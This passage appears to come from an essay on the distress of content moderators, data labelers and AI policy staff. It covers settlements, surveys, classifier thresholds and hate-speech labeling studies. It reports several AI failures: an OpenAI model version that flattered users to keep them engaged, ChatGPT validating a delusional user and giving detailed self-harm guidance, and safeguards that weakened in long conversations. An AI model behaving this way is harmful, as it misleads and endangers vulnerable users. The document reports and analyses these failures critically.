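Facebook avoided most of these questions by settling for $52 million. Selena Scola, who had moderated posts for Facebook through an outsourcing firm in California, sued in 2018 and said the work had given her PTSD, and other moderators joined her. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida.

Each was to receive at least $1,000. Those diagnosed with a condition such as PTSD could get more for treatment, up to $6,000 if they had several conditions, and could apply for up to $50,000 for other harm. Few could have received the maximum, since about a thousand such payments would have used up the fund. An equal split would have given each person roughly $4,600 before lawyers' fees.

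Facebook also agreed to change moderators' working conditions. Moderators who regularly saw graphic material would get weekly individual sessions with a licensed counselor, and monthly group sessions would be available. Facebook would mute videos and show them in black and white by default, and its outsourcing firms would screen applicants for emotional resilience. These measures were meant to reduce exposure to graphic material and its effects. They gave moderators no say over the rules they applied, and the main terms did not address quotas or pay.

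Because Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing, no court decided whether it owed moderators a duty of care or whether the videos had caused their illnesses. The agreement didn't cover moderators abroad, such as those who later sued in Kenya.

A similar deal might work for the Schuster plaintiffs, since a fund can pay for diagnosis and treatment without a trial over causation. But payments tied to diagnoses would do little for someone whose only injury is guilt, and showing video in black and white would not help a contractor who writes text.

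### A union's survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers such work in the United States more broadly. For the report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. About one in five was an independent contractor (the report gives both 19 and 23 percent).

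The union tested the questions on its own members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. Unhappy workers were probably more likely to see and answer it. The union was also organizing people at GlobalLogic, and its president used the report's release to argue that "the solution to this organized greed is organized labor", according to Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The percentages describe the people who answered and may overstate how common problems are among American data workers.

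| Mental health support from the employer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Therapy by phone or video | 22% |
| Paid wellness time | 11% |
| Time limit on sensitive content | 1% |
| Other services | 9% |

Only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer, so many of the rest may have had to find and pay for therapy themselves. One or two people had a time limit, which is a standard recommendation for moderators.

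Seventy percent said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent believed they would be fired if they didn't sign. Workers who opt out may also lose income. One Telus worker, who had seen videos of people dying and cats being tortured, said there might be no other tasks available. Even if Scale's contributors can opt out at any time, as the company says, that option may offer little protection to someone who needs the money.

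A former Outlier worker described another kind of pressure, on a project where contributors tried to make an AI system misbehave. They had two hours per task and earned nothing if they hadn't succeeded by then. Under such a rule, a red-teamer who stops because a conversation upsets her loses more pay the later she stops. She also has a reason to try something nastier as the deadline approaches. This is one interviewee's account, separate from the allegations in Schuster.

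The researchers also asked people what worried them about AI. Seventy-four percent were concerned about disinformation, 60 percent about job losses, 54 percent about surveillance and 47 percent about the suppression of free speech. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought they were training it to replace their own.

These answers show unease, but the researchers didn't measure moral distress, and many people who have never labeled data share these worries. Some workers didn't know enough to judge what they were contributing to. One had labeled satellite images and wondered, "what are those used for?" Another, at Outlier, expected the work to be used for warfare and policing that they didn't support. That is closer to moral distress, especially if the worker couldn't afford to quit, and 86 percent of respondents worried about paying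 their bills.

The time limits fit Jameton's idea better. A Telus worker who had to check whether YouTube videos broke the rules said the pay covered five minutes, even for a video that lasted three hours. The worker knew the job required more time, but the extra time would have been unpaid. More than half of the respondents with time targets said the targets were often too short for accurate work. The researchers didn't ask respondents how much this troubled them.

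One worker, who had complex PTSD and was employed by a GlobalLogic subcontractor in Texas, said sensitive content usually caused several problems, but that the worst part was "knowing that I have to stay silent" or risk losing the job.

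## Policy staff who write the rules on harm

The American data workers who answered the union's survey had little say over the rules and time limits they worked under. Policy staff write such rules, and any rule on a subject like suicide will probably hurt someone.

### Choosing a cut-off

Suppose a company runs a classifier on 1,000,000 conversations to find users at risk of harming themselves, and 1,500 of the conversations involve a person at risk. The staff can choose between two cut-off settings. Setting A catches 90 percent of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Setting B catches 75 percent and wrongly flags 0.2 percent.

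| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk caught | 1,350 | 1,125 |
| People at risk missed | 150 | 375 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 1,997 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 36% |

Most flags are wrong under either setting because people at risk are rare. A footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease, where most people who test positive can be healthy.

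Moving from B to A catches 225 more people and wrongly flags 7,988 more, or about 36 for each extra person caught. Picking A means accepting those extra false alarms and treating one missed person as at least as bad as about 36 of them. Whoever picks B accepts missing the 225 people, and treats each miss as no worse than about 36 false alarms.

Whether 36 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only adds a crisis line number, a false alarm may briefly annoy a nurse or a novelist, and A looks clearly better. If the company alerts a teenager's parents, 36 false alarms could mean 36 frightened families and some teenagers who stop confiding in anyone. If employees check every flagged conversation, they have 11,335 to read under A and 3,122 under B. Policy staff who choose A to miss fewer users may therefore more than triple the amount reviewers have to read,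 some of it disturbing.

Sometimes nobody acts on a flag. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety and policy research at OpenAI, on the case of a user named Brooks who became delusional while talking to ChatGPT. Adler says OpenAI had classifiers that could detect that the chatbot was validating Brooks too much, but the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". No cut-off for flagging would therefore have helped him. Brooks also wrote to the support staff several times, and they gave him advice about personalization settings.

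### OpenAI's rules on suicide and emotional dependence

OpenAI's staff were arguing about dependence two years before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, outside developers were using the company's language model, including the maker of Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave her disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to decide for themselves. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

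By April 2025, ChatGPT's product team was paying close attention to how many users came back each day or week. That month it tested a new version, known internally as HH, which users preferred and returned to more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH flattered users and tried too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25, and decided two days later to withdraw it after users complained. Engineers then found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, which in effect let users label flattery as good.

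OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. Over the following months, reports of users in crisis accumulated. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

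On October 27, 2025, OpenAI described how it was now making its rules. Staff write guides, called taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and what the chatbot should and shouldn't do in one. Outside experts review the definitions, engineers train the model to follow them, and the company measures how often it does. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's. Labelers do the same kind of work, but they usually have far less influence over the rules.

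The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. That is better than the 50 percent expected by chance, but two clinicians would still give opposite answers on roughly a quarter of the replies. They were judging difficult conversations and would presumably agree more often about ordinary ones.

OpenAI treats these disagreements as a guide to where professional opinion differs, but a labeler's disagreement rarely gets the same treatment. Dina, the invented labeler, would lose accuracy points for objecting to the suicide rule even if some of the psychiatrists would have agreed with her.

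The disagreements also affect how to read OpenAI's results. On more than 1,000 hard test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the new model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. That score measures how well the model follows the company's rules, not whether the rules are right or how users fared afterward. Clinicians also compared the new model's replies on this subject with those of an older model, GPT-4o, and found 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model. This is better evidence, though OpenAI organized that comparison too.

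OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a figure of 800 million weekly users, which makes that about 1.2 million people. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprinted opinion piece, Adler objects that OpenAI published such figures without earlier ones for comparison. The company did compare its models' replies, but it did not show whether more or fewer users were in trouble than before.

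The rules on dependence involve a different tradeoff. OpenAI's guide separates healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. If a user says he prefers talking to the chatbot, the chatbot should be friendly and encourage him to spend time with other people. That may protect someone who is withdrawing from his friends, but it could hurt someone who has none. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend.

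Making ChatGPT safer also has a commercial cost. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The staff who wrote rules against excessive attachment were working for a company that wanted more people to return every day, though a company can gain users without making any of them dependent.

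In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that newer models did much better than older ones when a crisis was obvious, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. It had tested 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymized information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. In September OpenAI published its own test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, which also covers everyday conversations about stress and relationships (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

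### The Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In 2025, the company added that ChatGPT should respect users' real-world relationships and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and show care. OpenAI announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes harm minimization as keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, and supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

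The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict. When they do, OpenAI generally wants the model to mention consequences the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. The company warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email.

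The email example is little help with suicide, because people can apologize for an email. Suppose a user wants to talk about his suicidal thoughts and asks ChatGPT to stop mentioning the crisis line. Mentioning it again would go against his stated wishes but may minimize harm. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He also finds the new document mostly similar to the old one, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged.

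A list of values also can't settle how many false alarms one missed user is worth. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

### What staff have said about the work

People who have done this work at OpenAI have told reporters a lot about the decisions but very little about what it was like to make them.

The Model Behavior team comes closest to moral distress in Jameton's sense. Its members thought HH was a mistake, and the company overruled them. But the member who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said only that HH felt off. It is unclear whether the team thought releasing HH was morally wrong or just thought it was a bad product, or whether the release distressed any of them.

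Another group of OpenAI researchers had studied ChatGPT's emotional effects with a team at MIT. In a month-long study of 981 people, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and the researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The idea made no progress for months. The skeptics had a point, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, but a reminder to take a break is an easy precaution. This is the kind of case Jameton's critics describe, because the researchers didn't know they were right and were held back partly by their own doubt about how hard to push.

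Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The article doesn't record whether she felt guilty, angry or vindicated about this. In the Replika dispute, at least, the company's final position was close to the one she wanted.

Resignations reveal even less about distress, because people leave jobs for many reasons. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, left in 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". He was criticizing the company's method, which doesn't show that he was distressed. The Decoder reports that Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how models should respond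 to emotional dependency, moved to Anthropic, but it doesn't mention distress either.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A woman called Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living, though her job sounds closer to a moderator's than a rule-writer's. OpenAI has written that cases of users in acute crisis "weigh heavily on us", but a corporate statement is not evidence of how employees feel.

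None of this shows that the staff are fine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were investigating how ChatGPT affected users and had little reason to report on employees' health. Some of the people they interviewed spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs.

### The comparison with veterans

Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026) argue in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* that many employees on trust and safety teams, which write and enforce a technology company's rules against abuse, suffer moral injury. Skeadas works at a nonprofit that tests AI systems, Louie founded a group called the Moral Innovation Lab, and Roberts is a Marine combat veteran who works on moral injury.

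Many people join these policy teams because they want to protect others, and a good number are veterans. Their employer may then praise or promote them for work they privately doubt does any good, which leaves them both proud and ashamed. Red-teamers similarly told Zhang and colleagues that being good at producing harmful output could make a person feel worse.

Skeadas and colleagues think a more common cause is watching a company ignore harm that it could reduce. Anyone who objects risks a reputation for undermining the team, so people keep quiet and then feel inadequate. Layoffs, which have been frequent since 2022, add to the distress because employees know that the protections they built may weaken once they are gone. The Trump administration has also barred people involved in "censorship of protected expression" from H-1B visas, which are for highly skilled foreign workers. Skeadas and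 colleagues see the ban as a further betrayal by those in authority.

The events at OpenAI show that the second situation occurs. The company released HH over the objections of the team that checked it, and set the break reminders aside for months. But these events aren't enough to support the claim by Skeadas and colleagues that moral injury is "not an aberration but a recurring condition" in these teams, and the researchers offer no survey or interviews as evidence. Their one prevalence figure, that at least half of combat veterans show signs of moral injury, can't be applied to people who write content rules.

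Skeadas and colleagues rely mainly on similar symptoms, saying that trust and safety staff and soldiers both report burnout and grief about the job. But an accountant who has been laid off might report the same symptoms without having a moral injury. The comparison works better for the causes, since both groups may have to carry out decisions they think are wrong in situations where other people can get hurt. However, soldiers can't quit, and some have killed people. Skeadas and colleagues acknowledge that people closer to violence may have worse symptoms, and they call for research on trust and safety staff. Their comparison is a reasonable hypothesis for that research.

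### Whether authority protects

Policy staff are arguably also the best protected people in this line of work. They can change a rule they think is wrong, or at least argue with the person who can. Krueger wrote memos about Replika, whereas Dina can only write in a comment field. Staff also usually earn far more than labelers and can more easily afford to leave, unlike Michael Geoffrey Asia, whose rent was overdue, or the moderators in Africa whose work permits depended on the job.

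Policy staff may also see more of the good they do. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk to colleagues about making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people came up to him at lunch afterward or wrote to say how much the work mattered, and that some offered to help. In Spence and colleagues' survey, moderators who heard how their work helped users were less distressed. But a senior executive talking to reporters is likely to mention encouragement, and the survey covered moderators, so neither is strong evidence about ordinary policy employees.

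Skeadas and colleagues partly concede the point about power, since they consider moral injury especially acute among moderators and labelers, who must comply with decisions they object to if they want to keep their jobs. If they are right, people with more say over those decisions should suffer less, at least from being overruled.

However, greater authority could plausibly reduce moral distress and still leave a person more exposed to the guilt of moral injury. A labeler who hates a rule can tell herself that someone else wrote it, but the person who chose Setting B in the classifier example knows that it misses 375 people, 225 more than Setting A would have. If one of them dies, she may learn his name from a lawsuit, when revising the cut-off can no longer help him. But if she made the decision with colleagues and clinicians and can defend her reasons, she may be less inclined to blame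 her own character.

None of this evidence settles which of the two views is right. The OpenAI interviews show that influential staff were sometimes overruled, but the reporters didn't measure distress or guilt, and Skeadas and colleagues base their argument on other people's injuries. A useful survey would ask policy staff whether they can block a decision or only advise on it, how often the company has overruled them, and whether they feel guilty about harm that followed. It would need to measure moral distress and moral injury separately, because authority could reduce one and increase the other. Job titles would be a poor substitute for asking about power, since the Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone but couldn't stop the release of HH.

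## Hate-speech labeling: does distress change the labels?

Policy staff can move a classifier's cut-off, but its scores depend on the labels it learned from. If distress changes how people label, it can change what an AI system treats as harmful without anyone deciding to change the rule. Hate speech is the best place to look for this effect because researchers have studied both how labelers react to hateful posts and why they label the same post differently, though mostly in separate studies.

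The evidence that labelers are distressed is thin. In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) warn that people who label hate speech risk emotional numbing and vicarious (or secondary) trauma. They have built hate-speech datasets themselves and say the exposure was hard on them. But their paper is a literature review, and much of the research it cites is about content moderators or trauma therapists. They mention a survey of labelers and researchers in the methods section, then say in the limitations section that they lacked the ethics approval to survey or interview anyone.

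Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, did talk to labelers. They hired two groups of four Americans to label nearly 12,000 comments from news sites for qualities such as compassion, moral outrage and alienation (language that treats a group as inferior). They report that toxic comments distressed the labelers and reduced the time they were willing to work. One found the job "disillusioning and demoralizing" at times, while another felt no major or lasting effect. These remarks come from a handful of people, and the paper gives no distress scores or count of the hours lost.

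In periods with more toxic comments, the project's labelers agreed less about qualities such as reasoning and compassion. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues attribute this to the material, because the toxic batches contained almost no reasoning or compassion and the labelers were searching for any example they could find. Someone could easily mistake this drop in agreement for an effect of distress on the labelers.

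### Three labelers and a majority vote

Researchers recruited 36 people to label *HateDay* (2024), a dataset meant to represent one day on Twitter, with three people for each language or country. They told the labelers to follow the guidelines strictly and kept the majority's answer for each tweet. All three agreed on 93.4 percent of the tweets, and two out of three agreed on another 6.4 percent. Agreement is easy when most tweets are harmless, and the majority vote matters only for the few on which people differ.

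Suppose three labelers each have a 0.60 chance of flagging a borderline post as hateful, and they decide independently. The chance that all three flag it is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so a majority flags the post 64.8 percent of the time. If months of exposure make slurs seem ordinary and each labeler's chance falls to 0.45, a majority flags it only 42.5 percent of the time. A 15-point drop in each labeler's chance of flagging the post therefore lowers the chance of a majority flagging it by about 22 points.

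Hiring more labelers would make the drop in flagging larger. With five labelers, the chance that a majority flags a borderline post would fall from 68.3 to 40.7 percent if all of them habituated. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but on a borderline post it magnifies a change that everyone shares. If only one of three labelers habituates, the majority still flags the post 57.6 percent of the time. The majority's decision also changes less in obvious cases. If each of three labelers' chance of flagging a blatant threat falls from 95 to 80 percent, the majority's chance falls from 99.3 to 89.6 percent.

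A company that checks quality by measuring how often labelers agree would probably miss the change. All three labelers give the borderline post the same label 28 percent of the time before they habituate and 26 percent afterward. To detect the change, the company would have to mix in posts that the same people had labeled months earlier, or compare their labels with those of newcomers.

### From the labels to the model

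Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether small changes in how people label affect the trained model. They took 3,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech collection and recruited 917 Americans online. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and labeled up to 50 tweets. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts and collected three labels for each tweet in every layout.

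| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

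The layout alone raised the share of hate-speech labels by as much as a quarter, from 26.8 to 33.5 percent. Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout, using a language model called BERT. The classifiers differed in accuracy and in their predictions for tweets outside their training data. Agreement between the hate-speech classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

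Some of that disagreement would have occurred anyway, because different people labeled the tweets in each layout. A second set of labels under the same layout would have shown how much, but the researchers didn't collect one. The experiment is still good evidence that a shift in labeling can affect the model, but it doesn't show that distress causes such shifts, because it varied the screen layout rather than the labelers' distress.

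The paper mentions fatigue once, as a possible explanation for why classifiers for offensive language did worse on test labels from people who had answered the offensive-language question in a second pass through the batch. Those people may have been tired by then. But classifiers for hate speech did no worse on labels from people who had answered the hate-speech question second, so fatigue is a weak explanation.

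*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies a similar argument to chatbots, which learn partly from people who compare two replies and pick the better one. It suggests that strain could change which replies people pick. If strain affects a fraction *f* of the comparisons and changes the chance of picking a certain kind of reply by δ in those comparisons, the overall rate at which people pick it changes by *f* × δ. With *f* at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, that rate would be 53 percent instead of 50. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

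Training can then enlarge a small change in the labels. In their model, if labelers choose a reply 53 percent of the time instead of 50, its learned score rises by about 0.12 relative to the alternative. The odds that the finished chatbot gives that reply are multiplied by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. This calculation assumes ideal training, and real training may fall well short of that.

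Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk guess that people under strain would prefer replies that comfort and validate the user immediately and are slow to redirect them. A chatbot trained on such preferences might respond to a suicidal user differently than the policy staff intended. They say they have no direct evidence of this. A chatbot may also be warm because the company wanted it to be.

### Habituation and skimming

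Distress could change labels in at least six ways. The last column of the table covers evidence from people who label or review text, not from the general public.

| Route | Possible effect on labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Fewer flags on borderline posts | Experimental evidence that flags decline within a session, but none that habituation is the reason |
| Skimming and shorter sessions | More careless labels, and fewer from the people most upset | Correlational for skimming, anecdotal for shorter sessions |
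| Departure of the most affected | A change in who does the judging | Absent |
| Suppressing one's own judgment | Labels follow the rule whether or not it is right | Anecdotal |
| Adopting views in the material | Prejudice looks normal | Absent |
| Avoiding whole topics | Few or no labels on some subjects | Anecdotal, with one counterexample |

Outside labeling, there is reasonable evidence that people get used to hate speech. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand* reports weaker brain responses to other people's pain after exposure. According to the research review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, bystanders who often encounter hateful content tend to become desensitized and step in less. But labelers have to make a decision about a post that bystanders could scroll past. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech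 regulation* describes an experiment in which people judged posts much as moderators do. The researchers predicted that exposure to hateful posts would make people less tolerant of such speech. If they are right, labeling could make people stricter, at least for a while.

The best evidence that flagging declines comes from a further analysis of the layout experiment, described in an abstract for the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, held by Germany's statistics office, Destatis. In all five layouts, people were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive if it came later in their batch of 50. The researchers had grouped the tweets at random, so the later ones shouldn't have been milder on average, and something about doing the task made people flag less.

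Nobody measured how the labelers felt, and something other than distress may have changed their labels. Labeling fifty tweets is a short job, and people may have become bored or worked out how strict they wanted to be. A mild insult may also seem milder after several vicious ones.

Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) report a much steeper decline in *WarBias*, a test of whether language models hold stereotypes about veterans and displaced people in Ukraine. In the second round of checking, 34 volunteers swiped through cards with three sentences each and rejected badly made ones. They rejected 31 percent of the first five cards in a session, 29 percent of cards 11 to 20, and 7 percent of those after the fiftieth. The median time per card fell from 44 seconds to 17.

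The rejection rate fell partly because the people who stayed for long sessions rejected fewer cards overall. But all six of the most active reviewers also rejected fewer cards after their twentieth than before it. The order of the cards is a bigger problem, because the software served disputed cards first and the later ones probably had fewer faults. The reviewers were also judging whether the sentences were well made, not labeling hate.

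Makovska and colleagues could get around this problem because they had planted an error in about one card in ten. Reviewers caught 80 percent of these errors. If they caught fewer late in a session, the order of the other cards couldn't explain the drop. But the published breakdown by position doesn't include the planted errors, and with only 109 reviews of them, the comparison would have been rough.

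In the first round, every reviewer worked through the same list in the same order. Makovska and colleagues point out that any fatigue would therefore have affected the same items. A majority vote helps least in this situation, because the second opinion on an item comes from someone just as tired as the first reviewer. Varying the order would reduce this overlap and takes no extra work.

Over longer periods, the evidence for skimming is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests they were labeling without much thought.

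Speed did not explain the fall in agreement, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement was nearly perfect on tweets that all three students labeled within the same minute, and much lower when more than a day separated their labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues blame exams and deadlines, which spread the later work over weeks. The students may instead have sat together at first and compared notes, since three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet in the same minute. The study did not measure distress or reactions to hateful content.

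Drift does not always lead to fewer flags. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people labeled TikTok comments in a pilot and then in a main phase. The share they marked as anti-immigrant fell for three people, in one case from 30 to 16.5 percent, and rose slightly for the other three. The comments may also have differed between the two phases, which could explain some of the change.

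In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two people marked examples that annoyed them. Each saw the examples in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One person's labeling was steady after the first fifth of the work. The other's didn't drift within either batch, but this person marked more examples as annoying in the second batch, on a different day, and so if anything grew less tolerant. Both also showed ordinary inconsistency, keeping their original label on 61 and 67 of the 80 repeats.

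Hate-speech researchers rarely have records of how a labeler's accuracy changes over a controlled sequence. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines when a classifier should hand a decision to a person, and what happens as that person tires. The researchers used a well-known collection of 24,783 tweets that has no such records, so they had to invent the fatigue curves.

### Following rules, changing views and leaving

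A labeler can also stay alert and sensitive but keep her reaction out of the label. *The hidden health dangers of data labeling in AI development* (Arroyave Bernal, 2024) draws on interviews with labelers in Colombia that Arroyave Bernal did for his doctorate. They worried less about their mental health than about staying neutral. One, who had labeled tweets containing pornography and disturbing images, said the labels would be poor "if we let ourselves be influenced by the message". Many labelers there are migrants, and some work on projects that identify xenophobic posts. A migrant who suppresses her reaction to such a post may also suppress what she knows about it. Similarly, some Korean red-teamers in Kim and colleagues' study marked replies as safe although the replies had hurt them.

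*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar from nine interviews with Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks where clients can refuse to pay for work they don't like. Several people said they put the client's instructions above their own views. One followed definitions of hate speech that she didn't always agree with, and another said, "I'm gonna do what my overlord's telling me to". This is the constraint in Jameton's definition of moral distress, but the man quoted here sounds more resigned than distressed, and the researchers didn't measure distress.

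Suppression may not make labels worse by the company's standards. Labelers on *HateDay* and many other projects are supposed to apply the guidelines and leave their opinions out. Doing so improves the data if the guidelines are good, but helps hide their flaws if they are bad.

Hettiachchi and colleagues' study mainly concerns labelers' traits, which can affect how the labels change when people leave. They had 109 people label 30 tweets each, some of them misogynistic, then answer questionnaires on personality, morality and sexism. When people had to decide only whether a tweet was hate speech, left-leaning people flagged 29 percent of the tweets and right-leaning people flagged 42 percent. Left-leaning people also agreed more often with the researchers' own labels. People who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which treats women as needing men's protection, flagged more tweets (a correlation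 of 0.48).

"Moral integrity" had one of the strongest relationships to labeling. People who scored higher on it flagged more tweets (0.57) and agreed less with the researchers (−0.61). These are partly the same result, because the researchers considered 90 of the 140 tweets harmless, so anyone who flagged many tweets was bound to disagree with them often. The other half of the same moral questionnaire showed the opposite pattern, which is odd and makes the results from both halves hard to interpret.

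None of these traits is distress, and a correlation can't show that a trait caused a label. But if different kinds of people flag different amounts, the labels will change when one kind leaves, even if everyone who stays labels as before. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) mentions research in which more empathetic people saw more harm in hate speech. If empathetic labelers are also more upset by the work and quit sooner, those who remain will tend to flag less. That is plausible, but none of these studies compared the labels of people who left with those of people who stayed.

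The worry that labelers might absorb the prejudice they read is based on studies of people who were not labelers. *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a 2022 review, cites research suggesting that exposure to hate speech makes prejudice seem normal and increases bias against the groups it targets. A labeler who changed in this way might flag less, but that is not a safe assumption. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' sample, benevolent sexism was associated with more flags, and hostile sexism had little relationship with flagging.

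If labelers avoid whole topics, a classifier could have few examples of the worst material to learn from. One man told Hettiachchi and colleagues that he signs out of tasks that conflict with his values and does something else. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), however, labelers could skip any news article and its comments for personal reasons, and none did. People may not feel free to use such an option, or that material may have been bearable. Skipping would do little damage to a dataset if someone else labeled the skipped items and the project recorded who skipped what.

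### When the distressed labeler is right

Distress might improve labels as well as spoil them. A post may upset a labeler because she recognizes a coded threat against her community that her colleagues read as a joke. Or a rule may upset her because it leaves people unprotected.

A well-meaning company that wanted steady labels might move her to other work. Suppose she has a 90 percent chance of flagging the coded threat, and each of her two colleagues has a 50 percent chance. The majority then flags the threat 70 percent of the time. If a third colleague like the other two replaces her, that falls to 50 percent. The agreement statistics wouldn't show the loss, and if the reference answers came from people who had also missed the threat, her accuracy score would have been lower than her replacement's.

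Sang and Stanton give some support to this argument. They asked 170 people to rate one hateful and one harmless post on many features, such as whether the post encourages violence, degrades people or distresses its target. The ratings were related to people's personality and age, and to the final label. Sang and Stanton argue that the minority votes most projects throw away may contain information. The study used only two posts, so it can't show how often the minority is right.

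Distress isn't a reliable guide to which labels are right. Someone who has read too many threats may start to see them in harmless posts. It would make sense for the company to ask distressed labelers for their reasons and show the disputed posts to people from the group the posts are about. If those people usually agree with the labelers, the company should change its guidelines. Even then, the labelers' insight would be a poor reason to keep them reading abuse all day, because they could explain it to the policy staff in an afternoon.

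### A study that could settle the question

To test whether distress changes labels, researchers would need to vary labelers' distress while everyone judges the same test posts. They could recruit 200 people who already label hate speech and give a random half of them fewer hateful posts for two months, with the same pay, hours and number of items. Reducing exposure is easier to defend than increasing it. Every week, both halves would label the same 100 borderline posts in random order, including some hidden repeats. They would do this at the start of a shift, after a few neutral items, to limit the effects of tiredness and of having just read something worse.

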